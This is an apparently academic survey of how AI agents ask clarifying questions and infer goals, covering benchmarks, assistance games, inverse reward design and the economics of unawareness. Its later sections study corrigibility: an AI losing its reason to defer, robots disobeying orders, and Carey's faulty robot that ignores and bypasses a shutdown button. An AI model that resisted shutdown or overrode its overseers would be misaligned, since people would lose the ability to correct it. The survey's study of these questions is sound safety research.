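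The participants had the facts in front of them in plain sentences, so ignorance or a lack of words can't explain the 43%. They may not have realised that the agent needed the fact, or may not have wanted to type it. Some may also have thought the study's rules required them to hold it back, because they were supposed to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a particular van, and a proposed plan isn't a question. The language model worked under the same rule but applied it less strictly, so the comparison shows a real difference between people and simulated users. However, the 43% may be higher than it would be between colleagues.

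The missing facts did less damage than one might expect. The agent could revise a rejected plan twice, and even a bare "no" was a signal to look again. After any revisions, 7.6% of its plans were unworkable with people and 6.1% with the language model.

### Facts that change the plan

Tang and colleagues also measured how much each missing fact mattered. They score a plan's loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that breaks a constraint or costs at least twice as much as the best. For a fact $h$, they compute

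$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell_{\text{without } h}(x),\ \ell_{\text{with } h}(x)\},$$

where $x$ is a plan and the two losses are what it would lose if $h$ were false and if $h$ were true. This is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent never learns whether $h$ holds. Unlike the value of asking, it considers the worst case instead of an average, so it needs no probabilities.

In a task with two vans, the 10:00 deadline for the first van scores 0.353 when the agent knows only the records. A 10:40 deadline for the second van scores 0, because the same plan is best with or without it. The scores also depend on what else the agent knows. Once it has all the other facts, the score for the first van's deadline drops to 0.007, while the score for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. So a question can become worth asking only after another has been answered.

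Many of the facts that matter have look-alikes, such as the second van's deadline, that leave the best plan unchanged. The researchers tested four models on all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator that they had adjusted to answer more like the people in the study. (It left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans.)

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Asked about facts that matter | Asked about look-alikes |
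|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. The three models that asked regularly were only slightly more likely to ask about facts that mattered than about look-alike facts that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

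This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since a look-alike usually scores 0 only because of its actual value. Before asking, an agent can't know that the second van's deadline is 10:40 rather than 9:30, and a 9:30 deadline might have changed the plan. Some questions about look-alikes were therefore reasonable. The operator also refuses to answer open-ended questions such as "Any other constraints?", so agents get no credit on the benchmark for asking them.

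### Acting on the answer

An agent can ask the right question, get an answer and still not do what the person wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tracked requirements from request to result in 74 web-browser tasks, such as finding a gym or hiring a freelancer. A language model played 44 invented users, including retired people, experts in their field and people working to a deadline. Each user put the task in their own words, often leaving things out, and answered the agent's questions. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the simulated users.

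Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement. Some questions about stated requirements were probably sensible, since agents often asked for confirmation when a user had said they wanted to review something first.

The agent often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. It eventually met the requirement in 10 of the 33 cases where it asked on tasks that involved finding information, and in 14 of 20 on tasks that involved an action, such as booking a room.

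Agents ignoring the answers does not explain all 23 failures. When the original instructions stated the same requirements outright, agents met them only 61% of the time, or about 20 of 33. About 13 failures would therefore be expected even with a perfect answer at the start, and about ten more have some other cause. The simulated user might have answered vaguely, or the agent might have received the answer too late or lost track of it. The labels are also uncertain, because two human annotators often disagreed with the model that judged which requirements a user had raised, after correcting for chance agreement.

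Other results do suggest that acting on information is a weak link. The researchers examined 1,230 runs that scored lower than the original instruction had. In 60% of them, the agent took up what the user had asked for and still got part of it wrong. In only 17% did it lose points solely on things the user never mentioned. (In another 11%, the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and the automatic check counted this as a failure.)

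The answers could also do harm. About 9% of them conflicted with the task, and 78% added details that the task didn't include. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. When given the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and succeeded.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help either. Its completion rate on the simulated users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks where the original instructions were complete, the rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five runs went from success to failure because the simulated user's reply introduced a new condition, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone.

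How far this applies to real people is unclear. The researchers told the simulated users to answer as they plausibly would when the task didn't settle a question, so invented details were part of the design. A real person might have said "I don't know" about the year. And if a real person asked to confirm before hiring, an agent would be right to wait, even though the check counts that as a failure. Li, Cao and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users tended to be wordier, more polite and more complete in their first message. An agent that does well with simulated users may therefore get less information from real ones.

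### Showing examples instead of asking for rules

If the form of a question can distort an answer, a better form might improve it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2023) tested this with 388 people on three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person had five minutes to convey their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph, and others talked to GPT-4, which either made up cases for them to judge, asked yes/no questions or asked open questions. For the articles, two further groups rated existing examples.

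Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had written or said. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer.

Talking to the model usually worked at least as well as writing a paragraph. Yes/no questions led to better predictions on all three subjects, though the difference for the stolen bread could have been chance. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat rating existing examples. People generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

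The email task shows why a written description can fall short. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted `user@domain.edu`. The participant could recognise an acceptable address without being able to state the rule. On this task, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments slightly worse with their written paragraphs than with no information, though the difference might be noise.

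The model in these experiments chose its questions by its own judgment. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that a system that explicitly tracked its uncertainty chose better "this or that?" questions than a language model alone. That fits the Battleship results, where choosing questions by calculation also helped the weaker models.

Concrete cases help most when people know what they want but can't put it into words. A manager who can't state a rule for when two records belong to the same customer can still sort ten pairs into matches and non-matches. What the assistant learns depends on the pairs it picks, so it should include hard ones, such as records for two people who share an address.

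A draft can also help someone who knows a fact but doesn't see that it matters. A manager who sees that the sample list no longer includes the date of a customer's first order may remember that the accounts department uses that date. This works only if the draft shows the consequence. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users who saw the agent's final message and open tabs thought 56% of failed action tasks were done. This fell to 27% when they also saw what had changed on the website. An assistant cleaning the customer list should therefore show the manager which records it would delete, as well as the tidy result.

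The Ask2Decide sessions suggest that the manager may respond only with "that's wrong". The assistant then knows that a requirement is missing but not what it is, so it needs to ask a specific question, such as which deleted records should have stayed.

Examples protect less reliably against answers shaped by the question. They avoid loaded words such as "forbid", but the choice of examples can steer people, as a list of options does. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for this influence by comparing the later judgments of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no difference. With 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, they could have missed a small difference. Because the comparison covers only later judgments, it also can't show whether people would have answered differently if the model had asked its questions another way.

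Examples help least when the user doesn't know the answer, because people can react to an example without knowing whether it is right. The agent that asked for the year should have read the dates on the website and told the user that only 2024 was available.

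## Reward learners that ask about their goals

Many learning systems receive their task as a reward function, a score that they try to maximise. Like any specification, a reward function has gaps, and an agent can exploit them. A robot vacuum that earns points for picking up dirt, for example, scores highest by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore designed agents that treat the designer's real goal as unknown. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions, because the answers help it serve that goal.

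### A goal that only the person can see

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it watches the person act. It should learn to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. For example, if the person wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make it for them.

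In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward alone makes teaching worthwhile whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

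The robot in this example can't ask questions, but we can calculate what one would be worth. If the robot knows nothing, its best choice is making 50 of each, worth 50. If it can ask "Do you prefer staples?", it will make 90 of the preferred kind, worth 67.5 on average. Knowing $\theta$ exactly would raise this only to 67.8, so one yes/no question provides nearly all the value that any question could.

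The designer of an assistance game must supply the set of possible rewards and their starting probabilities. The game also assumes that the person knows their own goal, which Slovic's evidence on constructed preferences calls into question.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An assistance game requires the robot to be uncertain, but doesn't specify what it should be uncertain about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the reward function the designer wrote. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it has no reason to go around if it takes the reward function literally.

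Inverse reward design works as follows:

1. The robot takes the setting Alice had in mind, a map of dirt and grass, and works out how her written reward would make it behave there.
2. For each possible true reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would have been.
3. It assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward that led to good behaviour on her map.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to turn this assumption into a probability for each possible true reward.
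5. In a new setting, it chooses a plan that does tolerably well even under the least favourable of the likely rewards.

The assumption in step 3 is

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is the true value, on Alice's map, of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and $\beta$ measures how good the robot thinks she is at writing rewards. Her map has no lava, so $V$ is the same whether the true reward punishes lava, ignores it or favours it. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava at all.

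Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and can take four steps across one square of lava or eight steps around it. It assigns equal probability to three possible values for the lava square.

| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava is neutral | Lava earns 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average score drives into the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Being uncertain protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava. If this cautious robot could ask Alice about lava first, it would score −8, −4 or +6 depending on her answer, an average of −2. Asking would therefore raise its average score by 6 points, minus any points it loses by asking.

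Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps that were 5% lava. A robot using it drove onto lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. It still tended to avoid lava because the measurements looked unfamiliar. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

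Caution also has drawbacks. The robot avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as lava. Its behaviour depends on the baseline, meaning what counts as a score of zero. If the baseline is poorly chosen, the robot can settle on one option unless another is better under every possible reward. The researchers expected that the key to doing better would be asking the designer follow-up questions.

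The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, a record of the setting the designer considered, and features or measurements that distinguish lava from grass.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added the questions. In its example, Alice wants an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She first tells it to minimise the price, sees it pick a $6 flight with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stops. It then correctly picks the $7 nonstop flight, so she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because none of the agent's mistakes involved one. On the next set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight ticket.

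With inverse reward design, the agent would be unsure about overnight flights but couldn't learn what Alice wants, because it only knows which of the original flights was best. The active version therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong. Both ignore stops, but one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, so the agent learns that she will pay extra to fly by day. She didn't have to remember the issue herself, because the question made her compare flights she would otherwise have ignored.

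The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. It can ask Alice to pick from a short list of reward functions, or to set the weight of one or two features while the others stay fixed.

The researchers tested this on simulated flight shopping and on a grid where the agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. There were usually a million possible rewards. After as few as five questions, choosing from short lists, even random ones, led to better decisions in new settings than choosing from every possible reward at once. Selecting the lists by information gain improved decisions further. But when the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward didn't depend on combinations of features, it became confident and still chose badly.

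Simulated designers answered all the questions, and their mistakes followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret their answers. Real designers might find it hard to compare two unfamiliar reward functions.

The active version also can't find out about lava. Alice answers by looking at what each reward function would make the agent do in the original setting, and if that setting has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the behavior she sees. So besides the features and possible rewards, this design needs an example setting that contains every important feature.

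### Inventing situations to ask about

ReQueST avoids this by making up situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for agents that know neither the reward function nor which situations are unsafe. The agent first uses recorded data to learn a model of its environment. It then uses the model to generate short sequences of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

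The agent looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree most;
- behaviour they rate highly, which exposes mistakes the agent would otherwise exploit;
- behaviour they rate as terrible, which shows the person what the agent takes to be unsafe;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square area to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap during testing. Agents that asked only about places they had visited never learned that the trap existed, and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

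The high-rated behaviour was useful too. The system had wrongly learned from its first examples that, because going up and to the right led to the goal, going further that way must be even better. It therefore generated a hypothetical example of doing so, which the simulated user labelled neutral.

ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, where questions about terrible behaviour helped most because the other agents rarely drove off the road. In a third test, it learned to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4, although the training setting contained only 5 to 9.

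These tests suited ReQueST. It could ask about any point on the map, while other agents could ask only about real experience, and the researchers deliberately kept the trap out of that experience. The model that drew the digits was trained on all ten. When the training and test settings were the same, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods on navigation and digits, and sometimes did worse. Simulated users supplied all the labels.

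*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn how it worked. People spent only 10 hours labelling clips of imagined behaviour, drawing a curve to show how well each clip was going. In the cliff-edge version, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard method, and most of those that did occur were falls by the contractors. The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average.

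The researchers also retrained the system without any recordings of falls, and it was about as safe. People could still warn the agent about the edge. But the researchers had told them to give low scores near the edge and the blocks, so the experiment doesn't test whether imagined situations would remind people of dangers they had forgotten.

ReQueST doesn't need a list of features or dangers, but it needs a model that can generate the relevant situation. Like membership queries, it could reveal the legal hold on the customer list only if some of the imagined records were under a legal hold.

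### Asking permission for side effects

The designs so far concern what the person wants. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) addresses what else an agent might change along the way. In its example, a robot has to switch something off on the far side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot sorts everything it could change into things it may change, things it mustn't, and things it's unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until someone gives permission.

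Asking about every unknown item would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. It starts by assuming everything is allowed and finds the best route, which crosses the carpet. It then assumes the carpet is off limits and finds the best remaining route, which involves moving a box and opening a door. It keeps ruling out items and replanning until no new items appear on the routes. The robot never needs to ask about a box that isn't on any of these routes.

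If the robot already has a safe route, it may ask one question about a limited number of items to find a better one. It chooses the question by *minimax regret*. For each possible question, it works out how much more another question could have helped in the worst case, then picks the question with the smallest such shortfall.

Suppose the safe route takes 20 minutes, crossing the carpet would take 8, and opening a door would take 12. The robot can ask about the carpet or the door, but not both.

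| What the owner allows | Time if the robot asks about the carpet | Time if it asks about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 12 |
| Carpet only | 8 | 20 |
| Door only | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |

If the robot asks about the carpet, it loses at most 8 minutes compared with asking about the door, which happens if the owner allows only the door. If it asks about the door, it could lose 12 minutes, so it asks about the carpet.

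This method doesn't require probabilities, which is convenient but can lead to poor questions. If there is a 10% chance that the owner allows the carpet and a 90% chance that they allow the door, asking about the carpet saves 1.2 minutes on average and asking about the door saves 7.2. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses a similar measure for questions about rewards. The agent can also use that measure to decide when to stop asking and act, which it can do once its worst possible regret is small enough.

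In simulations with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. It helped most when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. They also let the robot ask whether it could open a door and leave it open. This question was less useful than one about a carpet, because closing the door took only one extra step.

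Sometimes the robot starts without a route it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has it ask about one item at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that there isn't one. Suppose two routes go through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 50% for the door and 60% each for the carpet and the box. If the robot asks about the door first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes at once. If it asks about the carpet first, it needs 2.24, even though the answer is more likely to be yes.

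Finding the best order exactly took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The researchers' faster methods came close to the best order by favouring items whose answer would open or block many routes.

An agent that asks permission has less need to notice that something might matter. Suppose an assistant's description of a customer record includes whether the record is under a hold, and the assistant treats deleting held records as a separate kind of change. It would have to ask before deleting one, even if it didn't know what a hold was. If the description included only names, addresses and dates, nothing would prompt the assistant to ask about the hold.

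Someone must therefore list the features in advance, and the agent must know how its actions affect them. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) calls it "practically impossible" to identify every harmful side effect during design, because people use agents in many different places. Listing what an agent can change is easier than listing what would be harmful, but the first list can still be incomplete.

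### Larger games and unlisted goals

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to consider every combination of situation and possible reward. Twenty yes/no preferences produce over a million possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier experiments used small grids, about ten or fewer reward parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons. It uses a world like the building game Minecraft instead.

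Two papers from 2026 make the problem manageable by restricting it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that full planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it operates, and gives an exact solution for cases where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* covers a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. It guarantees that their average result will approach at least 63% of the best possible, but only if the person also follows an algorithm. Reducing the maximum shortfall from that level tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds if they agree on a code beforehand, and 10,000 times as many if they don't.

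Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who choose questions by their estimated value, use language models to avoid listing the possible goals in advance. A model generates several goals the user might have and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each goal would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its actions. The method still considers only the goals that the model generates.

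On household tasks, without any example users to learn from, this approach satisfied about half of the simulated users' preferences. An agent that always asked satisfied roughly as many, but asked eleven times as many questions. In the researchers' question-answering tests, human reviewers agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

The method also accounts for the chance that a user may correct a wrong answer. With a small model, it asked fewer questions when corrections were possible and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. A correction can also add to the list of goals, because the model proposes new candidates after each user message.

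## Gaps that the asker does not represent

The agents in the last section could ask about lava, carpets or overnight flights only because someone had given them a way to represent those things. Any asker that chooses questions by what it expects to gain has the same limitation. The argument has four premises:

1. The asker asks a question only if it expects the answer to be worth the cost.
2. It calculates that worth from its hypothesis space, the set of candidate interpretations it can consider.
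3. If all the candidates agree on a point, the expected worth of asking about it is zero.
4. On some points, all the candidates agree and are wrong.

It follows that the asker never asks about those points, however much is at stake.

For the customer list, all eight candidates imply a yes to "May I delete a record under a legal hold?", so the question gains zero bits. A yes would not change what the assistant does, so the question is worth minus five minutes. The calculation omits the 100 hours of extra work because it would not occur under any of the candidates.

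If the manager answered no anyway, the assistant couldn't update using Bayes' rule, because it would have to divide by the probability it had assigned to that answer, which is zero. The answer would rule out all eight candidates, which would at least show that the assistant's list was wrong.

### Gaps settled without noticing

An agent can also fail to ask about something it could easily have represented, as when GPT-5.4 searched for any badge instead of mentorship badges. Trinh and colleagues call this pattern "confident failure". If such an agent is told to look for a second reading of each phrase, it may find the alternative, and a question about it then gets a positive score. The same advice would not help a program that describes each record only by name, address and date.

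Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Most could explain what a legal hold is, so they can represent one. But the calculation covers only the candidates that the asker compares, so a model that compares eight programs without considering holds also arrives at zero. Such a model needs only a reminder, whereas a program that cannot represent holds needs a new feature. Huang and colleagues' agents rarely asked when a constraint was missing, which could mean that they could not represent the constraint or that they did not consider it.

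### Why standard models of knowledge leave out unawareness

Economists had the same difficulty describing people who fail to foresee something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. It would be absurd to say that this person knows they don't know about the regulations. Yet in the usual models, anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't.

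Some economists hoped to fix this with looser models. In one example, Sherlock Holmes knows that the dog would have barked at a human intruder and the cat would have howled at a dog. Neither made a sound, so he concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion and still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody could have come. In the model, he doesn't know that there was a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But the same model implies that Watson is aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of, which makes no sense.

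Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They assume three things about unawareness:

- Someone unaware of a possibility doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- Nobody can know, of a specific possibility, that they are unaware of it.
- Someone unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the homeowner is unaware of the driveway rule. The third assumption implies that they are also unaware of that unawareness. The first assumption then implies that they don't know that they don't know they are unaware of the rule. But the second assumption makes "the homeowner doesn't know that they are unaware of the rule" true in every possible state of the world, so the homeowner doesn't know something that is true in every state. This is impossible in standard models, where people know whatever is true in every state. So nobody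 in such a model is ever unaware of anything.

Weakening the standard assumption doesn't help much. Even if we assume only that people know obvious truths about the things they are aware of, it follows that anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single list of states for both the ways the world might be and the ways the agent thinks it might be. An assistant makes the same mistake if it treats its eight candidates as everything the manager could want.

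Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that does allow people to be unaware of things. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the 1998 paper doesn't establish that the standard models fail, and that these models may suit two of three notions of awareness.

### When awareness grows

Under Bayes' rule, learning can only remove possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how someone might add new ones. Columbus could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for discovering a new continent.

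They build the list of states from the available actions and their possible consequences. With two actions and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states, because each action could lead to either consequence. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. They give the new states probability by scaling down the old states' probabilities by the same factor, so the old states keep their relative likelihoods.

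Suppose someone mentions legal holds, and the assistant decides there is a 5% chance that one applies. The probability of each of its eight equally likely readings falls from 12.5% to about 11.9%, and readings that respect holds share the remaining 5%. A question about holds had no value before, but now it is worth asking. The rule doesn't determine the 5%, and it applies only after something has brought holds to the assistant's attention.

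### Fully updated deference

An agent that is unsure of its goal seems to have a good reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed assistance games, has advocated building AI with this uncertainty. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the agent can lose this reason to defer, and calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

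Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely. It would score 10 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while people would score 6 if they took over.

| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks a goal now | 3.3 |
| Lets people switch it off and take over | 6 |
| Watches people until it knows the goal, then acts | 10 |

The AI would rather be switched off than guess, but its first preference is to learn the goal and then act. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though its goal were fixed. The calculation gives the same result even if none of the three goals is right.

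The 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines an AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask which colour humans prefer but no reason to ask whether anyone wants paperclips.

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the right goal is on the list and the AI weighs its evidence properly, people are better off when it refuses to be switched off. They blame the problem on a bad list rather than on deference. Critics agree that everything depends on the list, but they wanted an off switch as a safeguard in case the list was wrong.

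### Robots with the wrong features

Milli and Carey both examined what happens when the list is wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes them as disagreeing over whether a robot's disobedience is a feature or a bug.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow the orders it receives. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Because people make mistakes, a robot that acts on what it infers they want can do better than one that follows every order.

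This holds only if the robot knows which features matter to people. Suppose it describes three vans by size and speed. The second is one step better than the first on both, and the third is one step better again. Someone orders the second because the third leaks oil. No weighting of size and speed makes the second van the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and sends a different van. It can't learn from the order that the person cares about oil leaks, because its descriptions don't include them.

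In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still learned to do well. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore both orders and a shutdown button. The robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose value depends on $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows $\theta$. In one case out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus sign.

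| | Safe action | Risky action | Faulty robot's estimate of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\theta = 1$ | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot knows that it is uncertain about $\theta$, but it prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so it sees no value in asking. If the person orders the safe action, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake. The robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1 in 5% of cases, and these cases lower the overall average score by 2.5 points. The other cases can't make up for this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2 points.

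Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and then stop any robot that disobeys. This yields 1 point in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can bypass the button will do so, and the losses return. Carey therefore wants a small, verified shutdown module that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

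*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will accept shutdown under certain conditions. One is that the agent knows everything the person has observed. This condition fails if the person has noticed something the agent can't represent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward can always meet five standard conditions for accepting correction. It instead proposes several separate rewards, with the ones for safety ranked above the one for the task.

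### Ways around the argument

An asker doesn't have to calculate the value of each question. A pharmacist can ask every customer about allergies without estimating the chance that this one has any. Similarly, an assistant could always ask before deleting data, "Is there anything here that must stay?" If the question takes five minutes and an important answer saves 100 hours, always asking saves time overall as long as more than one in 1,200 tasks produces such an answer. If the question takes only one minute because the assistant was sending a message anyway, the threshold drops to one in 6,000.

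But a manager who isn't thinking of holds will answer no. A checklist that mentions holds would work better, but its author would need to have met the problem before, as with the elevator.

The second premise can be challenged because the asker can add a ninth candidate, "none of these". Dekel and colleagues consider it quite plausible that people can know they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. If the assistant gives this candidate a 5% chance, asking "Have I missed anything?" could gain up to 0.29 bits. But "none of these" implies nothing about legal holds, so the assistant can't use it to score a question about them or to judge how bad the mistake would be. Economists have a theory in which people assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe, but each person still has to come up with the number.

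The third premise follows from arithmetic, but it matters only while the asker trusts its candidates, and surprises can undermine that trust. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys its first ten orders to test whether it has the right features. For each order, it infers what the person wants from that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features would nearly always choose the same action, so one that often wouldn't is probably missing a feature and keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others.

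Carey found a case where a robot passes such a test. Suppose the robot records a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person always chooses the better one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. When the robot acts for itself, it performs the worse one every time. Similarly, if the customer database doesn't record holds, deleting a held record looks to the assistant like any other deletion.

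A surprise can also come too late. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every example of safe behaviour is also an example of saferous behaviour, and the difference appears only once the system is in use. Similarly, if an assistant had cleaned lists for a year without encountering a legal hold, its perfect record would give no evidence of how it would handle one.

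On the fourth premise, someone else's candidates may not all agree with the asker's. If the assistant showed its program to the legal department, a lawyer could object at once, and that objection would serve as the counterexample in an equivalence query. The choice of reviewer matters more than the number of reviewers. If each of the manager's colleagues has an independent 5% chance of thinking of holds, it takes 14 of them to reach an even chance that at least one will. Several copies of one language model would probably do worse than those 14 colleagues, because the copies are likely to overlook the same things.

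### Pessimism about anything new

A reviewer has to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may fail to do this even when we would trust them not to cause the same disaster themselves. Their design therefore has a mentor who sometimes acts in the agent's place. The agent is a mathematical idealisation that would generally need far too much computing power to build. It works as follows:

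1. It considers a huge set of models of the world and gives each a probability based on how well it has predicted events so far.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%.
3. It finds the plan that does best in the worst of these models.
4. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan could lead to zero reward. (The first comparison includes some randomness.)

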